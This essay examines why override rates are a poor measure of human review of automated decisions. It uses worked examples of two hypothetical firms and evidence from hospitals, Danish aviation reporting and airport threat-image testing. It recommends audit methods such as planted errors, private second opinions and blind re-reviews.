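Both firms report an override rate of 1.5%, but Firm B leaves 17 times as many errors uncorrected. In 600 of its cases, a reviewer thought the output was wrong and approved it anyway. Checking the quality of the overrides would not reveal the problem, because all 150 overrides at each firm are correct. Frightened reviewers' overrides may even be unusually accurate, because they override only when they are surest.

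Firm B could easily choose the wrong remedy. If it trained its reviewers to notice every error but they still recorded only 20% of them, they would make 200 overrides and leave 800 errors uncorrected. If they noticed no more errors than before but recorded every one they noticed, only 250 would remain.

The same arithmetic applies to the Polish job centres, where counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. They would have changed that share if the system was wrong 0.58% of the time and they corrected every error, or if it was wrong 10% of the time and they corrected about one error in 17.

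The two firms have the same noticing rate only to keep the example simple. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people labelling images in online contests, describes how labellers tend to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. One in 50 outputs is wrong at Firm A, compared with one in ten at Firm B, so Firm A's reviewers may well notice a smaller share of the wrong outputs. If they noticed only half, Firm A would record 100 overrides, or 1%, and would have a lower override rate than Firm B despite having the better system and more candid reviewers.

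### Adding mistaken overrides

Reviewers also override outputs that were right. To include these, the formula needs a second part:

override rate = (share wrong × chance of noticing × chance of recording) + (share right × chance of overriding a correct output)

A third firm using the same system as Firm A could reach the same 1.5% override rate if its reviewers corrected 50 of the 200 wrong outputs and mistakenly overrode 100 of the 9,800 correct ones. That would leave 150 of the original errors and add 100 new ones, so the firm would make 250 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if it had no reviewers.

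A high override rate is no better proof of good oversight than a low one. The hiring managers who most often ignored the test in Hoffman and colleagues' study are an example. Ahn (2026) makes the same point about correction rates in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*.

Fear of penalties also suppresses mistaken overrides, so a firm that removes it should expect more overrides of both kinds, correct and mistaken. Suppose Firm B stops penalising its reviewers. They now override all 750 errors they notice, but also 1% of the 9,000 correct outputs, adding 90 mistakes. The firm's wrong decisions fall from 850 to 340, but a manager who looked only at the 90 new mistakes would think the change had failed.

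### Evidence from hospitals and aviation

Unrecorded disagreement is hard to count. Some of the best evidence that fear changes what people record comes from fields where staff are supposed to report mistakes and near misses.

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared drug errors in eight hospital units and expected fewer in units with better leadership. Instead, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. Edmondson argued that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors staff make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may matter more.

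The units ranged from punitive to open, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. One nurse described being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. These accounts support Edmondson's explanation, but eight units are a small sample, and the better-led ones may have made more errors for some unrelated reason. The study is good evidence that a low count can be a bad sign, but it cannot show what share of errors goes unreported in a punitive workplace.

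Reports of aviation safety incidents in Denmark fell quickly when reporting became riskier. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose what the reports contained. Airlines and other operators reproached the authority, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The number of incidents is unlikely to have halved in those two years. However, disclosure triggered the fall, and the presentation does not link it to any particular punishment.

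According to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol*, fear of legal action and damage to their careers also kept people in Danish aviation from reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. From that August, reporting was mandatory, confidential and non-punitive, as Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains. Because all three changes came at once, even a large rise in reports afterwards would not show how much the end of punishment had contributed. A bank that lifts penalties, shortens its override form and retrains its officers in the same month will have the same difficulty interpreting its override figures.

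Overriding also differs from reporting an incident because a nurse or pilot often has to admit a personal mistake, while a reviewer points out a mistake by the system, which may take less courage. But a reviewer's silence does more damage to the record. An unreported near miss is missing from the safety data. If our loan officer confirms a refusal that seems wrong, the bank's records falsely show that a person agreed with it.

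### Approvals as a measure of accuracy

Many organisations would count those approvals as correct outputs. Both firms in the example would then calculate that their systems are 98.5% accurate. Firm A would be nearly right, because its system is 98% accurate, but Firm B's is 90% accurate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on how people check AI answers, gives a formula for this bias. If θ is the system's true accuracy, s is the chance that a checker approves a correct answer and α is the chance that a checker approves a wrong one, the share of answers that checkers approve is:

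r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Reviewers at Firm B approve every correct output, so s is 1, and 850 of the 1,000 wrong ones, so α is 0.85. With θ at 0.9, r is 0.985. Reviewing ten times as many cases would only make the firm more confident in the same wrong answer.

The formula also works in reverse:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

If Firm B knew that its reviewers approve 85% of wrong outputs, it could work out that its system's error rate is 10%. But the override log does not contain this approval rate, α. A guess of 80% would put the error rate at 7.5%, and a guess of 90% would put it at 15%. If reviewers approve right and wrong outputs equally often, s − α is zero and their approvals contain no information about accuracy.

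*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how large the bias can be even when people are free to disagree. The researchers hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. For most of the experiment, the annotators picked out themes in what New Yorkers had said about health and vaccines. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's majority view using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones.

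GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when compared with those of people who had worked unaided, and the same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The choice of themes was subjective, so some annotators may have had good reasons for accepting a suggestion, and specialists might have resisted more. The researchers did not test penalties, which would presumably have raised the second score further.

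The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Of 200 excerpts, unaided annotators found four in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A benefits office that used reviewed outputs to report why people leave work could mislead its minister in the same way.

### Retraining on approved errors

If a firm uses approved outputs to train the next version of its system, it also trains that version on the system's mistakes that reviewers approved. At Firm B, 850 of the 9,850 approved outputs are wrong, or about 8.6%. At Firm A, the share is about 0.5%.

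The average understates the harm when the errors have a common cause. Suppose all 1,000 of Firm B's errors are refusals of people whose arrears arose during an illness. The training data then contain 850 of these people labelled "refuse" and 150 labelled "approve". Wrong examples outnumber corrections by almost six to one for the applicants whom the system misjudges.

The ICO suggests that if people regularly get decisions changed by contesting them, the organisation might add the corrected decisions to fresh training data. This is good advice, but it helps only with errors that someone corrected. The ICO's audit toolkit also asks for controls to stop human review from introducing errors into a system's future decisions. It describes the risk as inappropriate action by reviewers. An auditor should apply the same controls to wrong approvals, which look like inaction.

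Health researchers have described this loop for some time. The review *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains how an algorithm can relearn its mistakes when clinicians accept incorrect recommendations. Another review, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, reports that the outputs of a system in clinical use had influenced people's classifications. Those classifications then became part of the retraining data and affected how well the updated model seemed to perform.

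Testing the new version may not reveal the problem. In experiments for *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers deliberately corrupted training labels. Even with 25% of the labels wrong, a model scored well in validation when the validation data contained the same errors. Firm B would have the same problem if it used some of its 9,850 approvals as a test set. It needs separate test cases that people have judged without relying on the earlier approvals.

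Some systems are more likely than others to be trained on reviewers' decisions. Credit scoring models are usually trained on whether borrowers repaid, so an officer's approval of a refusal may never enter the training data as a label. The danger is greater in hiring, benefits and fraud detection, where the reviewer's decision may be the only label available. Recording such cases as "not overridden" instead of "correct" is a simple precaution against developers later mistaking them for checked answers.

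### Reports to boards and comparisons between teams

Firm B's board will probably see one line in a quarterly report showing that reviewers confirmed 98.5% of recommendations. A director could reasonably conclude that the system is ready for more kinds of decision, or that the firm is paying reviewers to change almost nothing. But dismissing the reviewers would raise the number of errors from 850 to 1,000, while letting them record what they notice would cut it to 250.

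The figures may also look worst just when the firm is improving. If Firm B ended its penalties and changed nothing else, its override rate would rise from 1.5% to 7.5%, leaving aside mistaken overrides. If it then used the reasons for those overrides to fix the system and cut the share of wrong outputs to 2%, the rate would fall back to 1.5%. A board that saw only the override rates would think something had gone badly wrong for a few months and then returned to normal.

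A regulator who receives the same line could make the opposite mistake and suspect Firm A. Its reviewers agree with the system 98.5% of the time because the system is good, but the regulator cannot tell that from the rate alone.

Comparisons within one organisation are no safer. Edmondson found that climates differed between units of the same hospital, and in the Harvard Magazine article she attributes the differences to small work groups and their particular managers. Bank branches could differ in the same way. Suppose two branches each review 1,000 outputs from the same score, 100 of which are wrong, and staff at both notice 75 of the errors. If officers at the first branch record every disagreement and officers at the second record one in five, the first will show 75 overrides and the second 15. A head office that ranks branches by how closely they follow the score will praise the second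 manager and ask the first to explain the overrides.

### Why a target override rate fails

A minimum override rate, which a firm might set if it worries about token review, can require reviewers to override correct outputs. Suppose the minimum is 3%, or 300 overrides in 10,000 cases, and Firm A has only 200 wrong outputs. Even perfect reviewers could meet the target only by overriding at least 100 correct ones.

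Firm B has more than enough errors to reach 300 overrides, but its reviewers can reach that number more easily by making trivial changes. If the software counts every change as an override, an officer can reduce a loan from £5,000 to £4,950. With 150 changes like that, the firm meets its target and all 850 errors remain. If the firm counted only changes from refusal to approval or the reverse, officers would look for borderline files in which nobody could criticise either answer, and would still avoid the disagreements most likely to annoy a manager.

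A maximum rate has the opposite problem. Firm B's reviewers would have to override 10% of outputs to correct every error, so a cap of 2% would leave at least 800 errors uncorrected. Supervisors of banks' capital models ask for a maximum, but they expect a bank that exceeds it to look for faults in the model.

The ICO tells organisations to keep risk within "target levels". This guidance is about risk and doesn't support an override quota, though a hurried compliance team might read it that way. When outcomes go beyond the target levels, the ICO wants the organisation to assess its compliance swiftly and, if necessary, act, for example by temporarily increasing human scrutiny or by ensuring it has the safeguards that a solely automated decision needs.

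A better benchmark for the override rate is the system's own error rate, provided the firm has measured it independently. Ghanem (2026) recommends this comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. The comparison is also useful when reviewers sometimes override. If Firm B knows that 10% of its system's outputs are wrong and its reviewers override 1.5% of all outputs, they have corrected at most 15% of the errors, and fewer if any of the overrides were mistaken.

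This calculation gives only an upper limit on how many errors were corrected. A firm with an error rate of 10% and an override rate of 10% may have corrected every error or overridden 1,000 correct decisions. The error rate also has to come from a source other than the approvals, such as planted errors or a separate check of the outputs.

### Reasons, review times, complaints and appeals

Most organisations keep other records that can help explain an override rate. The most informative are reviewers' reasons for overriding. If reviewers cited arrears during an illness in 60 of Firm B's 150 overrides, the developers would know to examine how the system treats such arrears.

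Fear of criticism affects both how many overrides officers record and which reasons they give. An officer who expects criticism will override when the error is easy to prove, such as a mistyped income, but not when it is a matter of judgement, such as whether an illness excuses missed payments. The bank may then conclude that its score is sound and that the problem is data entry. Officers may also choose the reason that is safest to give, especially from a drop-down menu.

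A log of reasons for overrides doesn't cover the 9,850 approvals. Requiring reasons for those too would help Firm B only a little, because a frightened officer can write "consistent with file" under any of the 600 approvals that went against the officer's own judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of agreements, and an auditor who opens the file can see whether the reason is true.

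A very short review time can show that no real review took place, since nobody can read a ten-page file in four seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence that a review was sound. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who worked unaided averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, but the slower groups' answers still moved towards the AI's. These groups also reported more confidence, so asking them whether they felt sure would not have revealed the influence.

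Review times are more useful for choosing which approvals to examine. An officer who opened the letter about the illness, kept the file open for 12 minutes and then confirmed the refusal may have disagreed but decided not to say so, or may have taken a phone call while the file was open. An auditor who pulls 20 such files is more likely to find unrecorded disagreement than one who pulls 20 at random, but should not use the results to estimate how common it is across all approvals.

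Complaints come from outside the organisation, so a reviewer's fear does not suppress them directly. The ICO expects organisations making solely automated decisions to record whether someone asked for human intervention, gave their views or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it as a result. The number of complaints is still a poor measure of error. Ahn points out that it may be low because people do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. It may also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, since the ICO notes that people are more likely to contest a decision they do not understand. If a bank halves complaints by rewriting its refusal letter in plain English, its scoring may be no more accurate than before.

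Complaints also come almost entirely from applicants the bank has refused. An applicant to whom it wrongly lends £5,000 has no reason to complain, at least until the repayments become unaffordable.

Appeal results are better evidence than complaint counts, because somebody has looked at the case again. The ICO tells organisations using machine learning to expect that many challenges could succeed, because the person may be unlike anyone in the training data or the challenge may expose a poor design choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together. An organisation that reverses almost none of its contested decisions should therefore ask whether the people who hear appeals feel free to reverse them, since they may work for the same manager as the first reviewer.

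A high reversal rate also needs careful interpretation. If 100 refused applicants appeal and the bank reverses 40 of the refusals, that does not mean 40% of all its refusals were wrong, because people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal. Some applicants will also have sent documents with their appeal that the first officer never saw.

The bank can learn more by separating reversals that depended on new documents from those that depended on documents already in the file. If the letter about the illness was already there, the first officer either missed it or read it and confirmed the refusal anyway. The software's record of which documents the officer opened may help the bank tell which. Talking to the officer may also help, if the person asking has no say over the officer's bonus.

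## Testing reviewers with planted errors and second opinions

An organisation can learn how its reviewers treat wrong outputs by adding planted errors, which are test cases with a known wrong output, to their normal queue. An override log does not provide this information.

### Planted errors at the two firms

Firm A and Firm B both have an override rate of 1.5%. Suppose each mixes 200 planted errors with 10,000 real cases. Firm A's reviewers override 150 of the 200, and Firm B's override 30. If reviewers treat real errors as they treat planted ones, each firm can estimate how often its system is wrong by dividing its override rate on real cases by its catch rate on planted ones:

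Firm A: 1.5% ÷ 75% = 2%

Firm B: 1.5% ÷ 15% = 10%

Chance affects these estimates. Firm B's reviewers overrode 30 of 200 planted errors, so the 95% range for their catch rate is about 10% to 20%, and between 7.5% and 15% of the firm's outputs are probably wrong. The range for Firm A's error rate is about 1.9% to 2.2%, so 200 planted errors are enough to tell the two firms apart. Twenty planted errors would not be enough. If Firm B's reviewers overrode three of 20, their catch rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the firm's error rate anywhere from 4% to 47%.

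The division also assumes that every override of a real case was right. The third firm's reviewers corrected 50 of 200 wrong outputs and mistakenly overrode 100 correct ones. They would catch about 25% of planted errors, and dividing their 1.5% override rate by 25% gives an error rate of 6%, three times the true figure. Someone therefore has to check the overrides first and count only the correct ones, which gives 0.5% ÷ 25%, or 2%.

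Making the files takes most of the time, because each needs believable documents and an answer that experts agree on. At half an hour per file, preparing 200 would take 100 hours. Reviewers would then need 12.5 hours to check them, at 3.75 minutes each.

Two data-protection regulators suggest tests like this, which they call "mystery shopping". The ICO lists it among the "options to consider" in its audit toolkit, below the measures it expects. In the ICO's description, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This is puzzling because, read literally, it would test whether reviewers stick to a disagreement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was clearer about its own test, which used deliberately false outputs, and added that organisations could repeat it and also use misleading data. Neither regulator specifies a number of test cases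 or a pass mark.

Few published results show how well people who review decisions about individuals catch planted errors. The closest evidence comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault showed call screeners wrong scores, and they followed those scores less often than correct ones. Airports have much more experience with this kind of testing.

### False threats in airport X-ray images

At many airports, software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the fake image, so the test doesn't hide anything the passenger is carrying.

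In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. Those who scored higher on the projected images were more likely to find the real item, with nearly 1.5 times the odds for each standard deviation in score.

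Airport screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones. To find out why, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners images from an airport's own system. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These flaws raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out simple bags lowered it by about ten. A bank's tests would likewise overstate how well its reviewers catch errors if the test files held three documents and the real ones held thirty.

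Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones make a system look better than it is. If Firm B's reviewers are twice as likely to override a planted error as a real one, their true catch rate is 7.5%, and 20% of the system's outputs are wrong.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that can detect this problem, though there are no results yet. It is the share of the system's own errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of planted errors that the checker misses. Suppose Firm A independently finds 60 real errors, 30 of which its reviewers had approved. They missed half of the real errors but only a quarter of the planted ones, so the ratio is 2 and the test was too easy. Using the 50% catch rate for real errors, Firm A would estimate its system's error rate at 3%.

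Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, because people are worse at spotting things that are rare. Adding 200 planted errors doubles the number of errors in Firm A's queue but increases Firm B's by only a fifth, so the test may overstate how well Firm A's reviewers normally do by more than it does for Firm B's. Planting a few errors steadily all year is better than planting many in one week, because any extra alertness will last and help real applicants.

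The airport results support using planted errors to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about whether fear stops reviewers from acting on what they notice, because a screener who wrongly suspects a bag usually causes only a needless search, while our loan officer may lose a bonus. An officer who recognises a test file also knows that overriding it is safe. Frightened reviewers could therefore catch planted errors that are easy to recognise as tests and still approve real errors.

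### Private second opinions

Firm B's reviewers reported 15% of the planted errors. They may have failed to notice the other 170, or they may have noticed many of them and kept quiet. The firm can ask them privately to find out.

Just after deciding a case, the reviewer also records whether they think the output was right. The answer goes to internal audit or an outside researcher, and managers see only totals for large groups. Reviewers do this for a sample of cases that includes the planted errors, without knowing which errors were planted. The table adds an invented firm whose reviewers are rushed.

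| | Planted errors overridden | Planted errors privately marked wrong | What the firm should look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 150 | 150 | Training or time, for the 50 that nobody noticed |
| Firm B | 30 | 150 | Why reviewers approved 120 outputs they thought were wrong |
| Rushed firm | 30 | 30 | Caseloads, screens and training |

An auditor who saw only the overrides would give Firm B and the rushed firm the same advice, which would do little to help Firm B.

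The gap of 120 reflects reluctance of every kind. Some reviewers may fear a bad appraisal, while others may dislike the 15 minutes of extra work or believe that the bank prefers caution. A second question asking reviewers for their reason helps separate these motives. At 20 seconds per answer, asking both questions about 200 planted errors and 800 real cases takes about 11 hours of staff time.

Reviewers who distrust their managers may also distrust the private form, and mark a bad output as right to be safe. The measured gap is then smaller than the true one. The measured gap can also be too large if the firm asks a week later and lets reviewers reread the file, because they may spot a mistake they missed the first time.

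Reporting only totals does not keep answers anonymous in a team of three, but a technique called randomised response can help. Each reviewer privately tosses a coin before answering, says "wrong" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a single "wrong" what the reviewer thought. If reviewers truly think 75% of the planted outputs are wrong, about 87.5% of the answers will be "wrong", and the firm can work backwards: 2 × 87.5% − 100% = 75%. This makes the estimate less precise, and 200 answers give a range of roughly 66% to 84%.

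Private answers about real cases, unlike those about planted ones, create a duty to follow up. If our loan officer marks a real refusal as wrong, an applicant may be about to lose a loan, so whoever receives the answers must be able to send the file to another reviewer without revealing who doubted it. The coin method is unsuitable here because half of the answers would be noise.

### Judging the file before seeing the output

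A bank can also hide the score until the officer has read the file and recorded a decision. The software then shows the score, and the officer keeps or changes the decision. Ghanem recommends tracking how often officers record a first decision this way and how often it differs from the software's.

Suppose the initial judgments of Firm B's reviewers conflict with 150 planted outputs, but the reviewers override only 30 after seeing the outputs. Since every planted output is wrong, all 120 changes of mind made the decision worse. With real files, a change of mind can be sensible, because the score may reflect something the officer overlooked. The private question helps to show why an officer switched. An officer who was persuaded by the score will say the output was right, while one who gave in to pressure will say it was wrong, if they feel safe answering the form truthfully.

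If reading the whole file first adds three minutes per file, doing it for one file in ten would take either firm 50 extra hours per 10,000 cases. The procedure also changes the behaviour it measures. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgement first. That is a good reason to adopt the procedure permanently, but it also means a trial will overstate how independently reviewers behave on the usual screen.

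The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests two variations. Assessors could regularly decide a case without the algorithm, and an organisation whose algorithm selects people for checks could add some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. A fraud investigator who knows that ten of 100 files were chosen at random can't assume that every file contains something suspicious. The regulator warns that presenting outputs differently can change decisions, and that the organisation must treat people equally. A bank could run the trial on closed files to avoid giving one applicant in ten a more careful hearing than the others.

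### Re-reviewing approved outputs

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A blind second review avoids this problem by using real cases. The firm draws a random sample of cases in which reviewers approved the automated output, then removes that output and the first reviewer's name and decision from the files. Experienced people who do not answer to the same managers then decide each case afresh.

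In a sample of 400 approved outputs, re-reviewers who caught every error would expect to find about two at Firm A and about 35 at Firm B. From Firm B's result, they would estimate that roughly 6% to 11.5% of its approvals were wrong. Adding back Firm B's 150 correct overrides gives an overall error rate close to the 10% suggested by the planted errors. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

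At 15 minutes a file, the exercise takes 100 hours. Two experienced lenders may disagree about whether an illness excuses missed payments, so a third person should settle disputed cases, and the firm should report how many there were. Re-reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only three-quarters, they will find 26 at Firm B. The firm can check what share they catch by planting a few errors in the files they re-review.

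A re-review shows how many errors got through but not why. It does find real people whom the firm has treated wrongly, and the firm should correct those decisions. Finding 35 of them at Firm B would mean that there are about 800 more in the unsampled files.

### Surveys, leavers and pay records

Staff surveys are cheap, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation text supplies some of the questions, such as whether assessors face negative consequences when they go against the algorithm and whether they feel free to criticise it. "In the past month, did you approve an output that you thought was wrong?" is a better question than "Do you feel empowered?" because questions about events are harder to answer with a polite generality.

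Staff who are afraid may give positive survey answers or not reply at all, so each team's response rate is part of the result. If 90% of officers reply at most branches and 35% reply at one, someone from outside that branch should visit to find out why. Surveys also pick up rumours, which managers need to know about. If everyone believes that a colleague lost a bonus for overriding a decision, that belief will discourage overrides even if the story is false.

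People who have left can speak more freely, as the former naviHealth staff did. An exit interviewer from outside the reviewer's department should ask what happened after overrides, and could ask again six months later, when the person no longer needs a reference. Because people who leave may have a grievance, and a stable team may produce only two interviews a year, exit interviews are mainly useful for deciding which records to pull.

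Those accounts can be checked against pay and appraisal records. Suppose a bank has 40 loan officers, and over two years the 20 who override most receive average annual bonuses of £1,600, while the other 20 receive £2,000. The £400 difference may be a penalty for overriding, or it may arise because frequent overriders have poor judgement, handle harder files or work more slowly.

Random allocation of files rules out harder work as an explanation for lower pay. Blind re-reviews help to test whether poor judgement explains it, because the auditor can limit the comparison to officers whose overrides held up. If those officers still earn less, poor judgement is an unlikely reason.

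If bonuses depend on the number of files closed, officers who override more often can earn less because overrides take time. The pay gap may vanish when the auditor compares officers who closed the same number of files, but that adjustment hides the penalty. The auditor should report the gap with and without it.

As in the Polish job centres, a clean disciplinary record doesn't prove that reviewers are free to override the score. If a whole office learned to agree with the score after one dismissal five years ago, the last two years of records will be clean because there were no overrides to punish.

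### Protecting applicants and reviewers

No planted error should affect a real person. The bank should invent the applicant or thoroughly disguise a closed file, and the software must stop the case before it triggers a letter, a payment or a search at a credit-reference company. Changing a live applicant's output and correcting it later is too dangerous, because the correction may fail and the person has to wait for it. Random checks on people whom an algorithm did not select can also do harm, so a benefits office that uses them should check only papers it already holds and not demand more documents from someone it has no reason to suspect.

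Test cases also have to stay out of training data and the ordinary figures. If the firms counted them, Firm A's override rate would rise to 2.9% and Firm B's to 1.8%. Reviewers' targets should allow for the time test cases take.

Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not which files contain them. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about their test. Consulting reviewers also matters. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes how a change to the threat-image system at an Italian airport had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

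A manager may want to discipline reviewers who miss planted errors, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Disciplining reviewers would recreate the fear that the bank is trying to measure. They would learn to look for test files and override anything that resembled one, including correct outputs. Their private answers would become the least reliable, because an officer who privately marks an output they approved as wrong admits knowingly letting an error through. Officers would stop admitting this if their answers were used in appraisals.

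Individual scores are also unreliable unless they are based on many planted threats. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. When the images were hard enough, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. When results have consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and cite 0.9 as the ideal. Reaching those levels took an average of 214 and 481 threats per screener, respectively. In the last six months of the data, when most screeners scored highly, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 threats, more than any screener had seen.

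If 2% of our loan officer's 120 daily files were planted errors, it would take 200 working days to reach 481 planted errors. The number needed for loan files would differ from the number for X-rays, but a bank that judges an officer on ten planted errors is mostly measuring luck. The bank should report results by team and let officers see their own results so they can learn from them.

### The auditor's evidence file

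To judge what reviewers really contribute, which is what courts have asked about, an auditor should request these records:

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Test plan | Did the organisation fix the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate before it saw the results? |
| Planted errors | How many did each team override, how wide is the range, and who judged whether the cases were realistic? |
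| Private second opinions | How many planted errors did reviewers mark wrong but approve, and who could see their answers? |
| Blind re-reviews | How many approved outputs were wrong, counted separately for refusals and acceptances? Did the organisation correct them? |
| Override log | Does it give reasons, and does it exclude test cases? |
| Pay and appraisals | Do bonus rules, targets or disciplinary files make overriding costly, before and after adjusting for speed? |
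| Surveys and exit interviews | What were the questions, and how many people in each team replied? |
| Follow-up | What did the organisation change, and did senior managers see the results? |

Several of these follow the ICO's toolkit. The ICO asks for a documented test plan with sampling details and tolerances, and for reports to senior management. If a contractor does the reviewing, the ICO also expects the organisation to check that the reviews happen at the right stages and as instructed. The follow-up record matches *What else do we need to consider*, a chapter of the ICO's draft guidance where it asks organisations to have ways of diagnosing errors and to document how they will resolve them.

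The auditor should personally choose some of the files for re-review and watch an officer override a test case on the live screen. The auditor should also ask whether the organisation ran any tests that are missing from the file, because if it planted errors three times and kept only the best result, that result is weak evidence of how well its reviewers catch errors.

Few organisations will have everything in the table. If there is time for only one new exercise, a blind re-review of 100 refusals that officers confirmed is a good choice, because it needs no invented files and may get some applicants their loans. The auditor can then show officers the refusals that turned out to be wrong and ask each officer privately what would have happened if they had objected at the time.
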